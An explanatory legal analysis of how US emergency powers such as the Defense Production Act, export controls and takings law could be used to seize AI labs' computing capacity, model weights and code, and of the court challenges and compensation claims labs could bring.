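Anthropic waited 17 days for a preliminary injunction in California and 171 days for judgment. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule against the company. A 90-day order for accelerators could therefore end before any court decided whether it was lawful.

### The test for emergency relief

Courts apply much the same test to temporary restraining orders and preliminary injunctions. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a company must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the court's help, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that blocking the order is in the public interest. Judges in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, can accept "serious questions" about the merits instead of a probable win if the hardship falls much more heavily on the company. WeChat's users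 won their injunction on that basis.

A cloud company would struggle to show irreparable harm from the earlier order for 30,000 accelerators, because the Pentagon would pay it $194.4 million. A lab that had to hand over its weights would have much stronger evidence, since no later ruling could restore its exclusive control. Losing customers or reputation can also count as irreparable harm.

But severe harm may not be enough to persuade a court to block a taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that courts can't block a legally authorized taking for public use if the owner can sue for compensation afterward. A lab therefore has to argue that officials have no power to take the weights at all, as the steel companies successfully argued about their mills in 1952.

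### Obstacles to review

A lab should normally sue the official who will carry out the order, not the President. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to issue injunctions against a President since *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), and in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) it held that he is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts therefore can't review his reasoning under that act, but they can stop a cabinet secretary from carrying out an unlawful instruction. Officials could make an order harder to challenge by having the President sign the main findings. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Court refused to review how a President used discretion that Congress had left to him, and Title I of the DPA refers repeatedly to what the President "deems" necessary.

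The DPA's exemption from ordinary procedure, 50 U.S.C. 4559, covers "any regulation" under the act, according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. It exempts those regulations from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, which mainly cover how agencies make rules and hold hearings. It does not mention individual orders or the separate chapter on judicial review. Before 1992, the exemption covered nearly all "functions exercised" under the DPA. Congress replaced those words, which suggests that courts can now review a Commerce order in the usual way.

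Section 4559 also requires Commerce to give the public at least 30 days to comment on a DPA regulation. Commerce can issue a temporary regulation first if it finds "urgent and compelling circumstances". Cloud companies could challenge an industry-wide allocation order by arguing that it was really a regulation and therefore subject to the comment requirement.

Orders under the export-control statute, ECRA, are much harder for a lab to contest. ECRA expressly excludes review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a lab that received a letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026 would have to claim that the order violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the government's powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court said the second kind of claim rarely succeeds, comparing it to a "Hail Mary pass".

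Classified evidence also makes an order harder to contest. IEEPA lets the government show such evidence to the judge without showing it to the company, and judges sometimes allow this in other national security cases. The company's lawyers might then have to answer an argument they had not seen. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, as it can in secrecy-order cases.

Judges also defer to officials about military needs. In *Winter*, the Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, largely because senior officers said the limits would harm readiness. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Judges defer much less on what a statute means, as the tariff ruling showed. A lab would therefore do better to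 argue that "allocate" does not cover retraining a model than to argue that the Pentagon doesn't need the retrained model.

### What section 707 protects

A company that obeys a DPA order may have to break promises to other customers. Section 707 of the DPA protects it from liability for "damages or penalties" resulting "directly or indirectly from compliance", even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company that defies an order it thinks is unlawful has no such protection if it is wrong, which gives it another reason to comply first and sue later.

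The protection covers only what results from complying with the order. If an order required 30,000 accelerators and a cloud company cut off customers using 40,000, it would have trouble blaming the order for the loss of the other 10,000. The section also mentions only damages and penalties, so a customer could arguably still demand a refund of money paid in advance. A company that settles a customer's claim has no automatic right to recover the money from the government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Litigation Risks Related to the Defense Production Act* (2020).

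It is less certain that section 707 covers claims by people whom a product injures. The main case concerns Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam. The government used the DPA in the 1960s to make chemical companies produce it, and veterans later sued the companies over illnesses they blamed on the herbicide. The companies settled for $180 million in 1984, hours before trial. Two of them, Hercules and Thompson, then asked the government to reimburse them. Thompson, whose share was about $3.1 million, argued that the government had forced it to make the herbicide and so had implicitly agreed to cover its losses.

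The companies lost six to two in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). The Court held that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity", meaning that a company can use it to defeat a claim, but it does not require the government to repay a company that loses or settles. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he thought the companies should be allowed to try to prove that the government had implicitly promised to repay them. They claimed that the government had known more about the danger than they did and had left them no chance to bargain for protection.

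The majority did not decide whether section 707 covers claims by injured people. The Justice Department argued in its brief that the section protects a company only from customers whose orders it displaced or delayed, and the appeals court had agreed. AdvaMed's *Summary of Selected Provisions of DPA* (2020), a guide from a medical-device trade association, also warns that the section gives no blanket protection against injury claims. The section's wording is broad enough that it could also be read to cover those claims.

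This uncertainty would matter if the Pentagon made a lab remove a model's safeguards and the model then caused a fatal accident. The lab might have to rely on the government contractor defense, which can protect a supplier that followed the government's specifications and warned officials about dangers they didn't know of, so the lab should put its warnings in writing. It could also ask for an express promise of indemnity under 50 U.S.C. 1431, which the Pentagon can grant for some unusually dangerous work.

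Section 707 may not help a lab that gives in to a threat before any order exists, because it covers compliance with a "rule, regulation, or order". A well-drafted customer contract could fill this gap. In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), an airline sued over jets that arrived late while the manufacturer was giving priority to military work. The Fifth Circuit held that a contract clause excusing delays caused by the government also covered informal pressure from officials.

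### Contract price and rent

A company that fills a rated order receives the contract price, usually what it charges other customers, but the customers it displaces may get nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for a year. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, so it owed the buyer no compensation. If the Pentagon took a cloud company's accelerators, a lab that had been using them might be unable to recover its losses from either the Pentagon or the cloud company.

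If the government takes possession of a facility, it owes compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), officials had seized a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike but left the company's managers in charge. The government argued that it had not taken the mine. The Supreme Court disagreed and ordered it to pay $2,241.26, the part of the mine's operating losses that resulted from government control. The government could also owe compensation if it controlled an AI lab through the lab's existing managers.

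In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of an Omaha laundry, which the Army had used for more than three years, should receive the market rent and also compensation for any loss in the value of its customer relationships. An owner whose building is taken permanently can reopen elsewhere and try to keep its customers, but this owner was getting its plant back and couldn't reasonably be expected to build a second one in the meantime.

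Large compensation claims go to the Court of Federal Claims and must normally be filed within six years. That court can't hear a claim filed while the company's lawsuit over the same facts is pending in another court. A lab that has already asked a district court to block an order may therefore have to finish that case before seeking compensation.

### Thirty days in a lab's data center

Suppose the government lawfully takes over a lab's data center for 30 days. The site has 100,000 accelerators, and the market rent for a 30-day booking is $3 an hour per accelerator. The lab had been using 60,000 of them to serve customers, earning $8 an hour from each, and 40,000 to train a new model.

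| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market rent | 100,000 × 720 hours × $3 | $216 million |
| Lost revenue | 60,000 × 720 hours × $8 | $345.6 million |

Courts usually prefer the rent to lost revenue because the government took the use of the machines, not the business the lab ran on them. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a family for the loss of its corn-canning business when the government took its land. Rent is also easier to prove, because a lab claiming lost revenue would have to subtract the costs it avoided and any sales it moved to other sites. Lost revenue also leaves out the value of the interrupted training run.

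If the lab could rent 100,000 replacement accelerators at $3 an hour, $216 million would let it operate much as before for 30 days, with little lost revenue. This reasoning is weaker when every cloud company is fully booked. The lab could then cite *Kimball Laundry* and ask for more because some customers had left for good. If those customers had provided 5 percent of its revenue from the site, the lab would be losing about $17 million a month.

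The two sides might also disagree about the rent. If accelerators cost only $2 an hour on a long contract, the government might offer $144 million. *United States v. General Motors* (1945) would help the lab, because the Court held that payment for a short occupation should reflect the price of a short rental.

### Patents and copyrighted code

Even without an emergency or a seizure, 28 U.S.C. 1498 lets the government use a patented invention, or authorize a contractor to use it, without the owner's permission. The owner can't get an injunction against either and can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". Courts usually award a reasonable royalty. For example, if a lab had patented a training method, the Pentagon could pay a rival to use it to train a military model.

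The government can get a patent holder to lower its price just by threatening to use section 1498. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the Secretary of Health and Human Services suggested that the government might buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price by nearly half.

The section has a similar rule for copyrighted works, which include source code. But it doesn't require a lab to hand over code the government lacks, and it doesn't cover trade secrets. It also may not cover model weights, because labs rarely patent them and a file of numbers that training produces automatically may have no human author for copyright purposes. A lab whose weights the government had copied would therefore probably bring a trade-secret claim under the Fifth Amendment.

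### What a copied set of weights is worth

*Monsanto* gives a lab some support for a compensation claim. The company had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that the agency's use or disclosure of the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while a statute guaranteed confidentiality, but not if the law at the time gave companies notice that the agency might use it. By analogy, a lab that surrendered its weights under protest would have a stronger claim than one that had accepted a contract allowing the government to use them.

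Even a lab that proved a taking would struggle to price the weights, because there is no regular market for the weights of a leading private model. One possible measure is the cost of replacing them. Retraining the earlier model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would require about 83 million hours of H100 time at 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed, costing $250 million at $3 an hour. This figure excludes the researchers, the data and the failed experiments. A second measure is the license fee the lab would have charged for one copy on a military network. A third, which the lab would prefer, is the income it expected from being the only company with the model.

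If the government kept its copy of the model weights secure and the lab went on selling access, a court would probably set compensation close to a license fee. If the copy leaked, the lab could lose far more but might be unable to recover the loss. A loss normally counts as a taking only if the government intended it or if it was the direct and natural result of the government's action. The government could argue that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights and that this theft was not a taking by the government.

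Compensation may also do little to discourage officials from taking a lab's property. Courts' awards for takings generally come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent federal account, and not from the budget of the agency that gave the order. Awards can also take so long that the official who signed the order may have left office. Pewee Coal, for example, waited eight years for its $2,241.26. But an agency has to find the money for a rated order at the outset, so cost is more likely to deter it from buying computing time than from copying weights.

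A delay of several years would also make the money less useful to the lab. Courts value property as of the date of the taking and add interest, so the lab would still have a claim even if the model had since become obsolete. But the lab might have needed the money within months to train a successor, before its customers and researchers left for a competitor.
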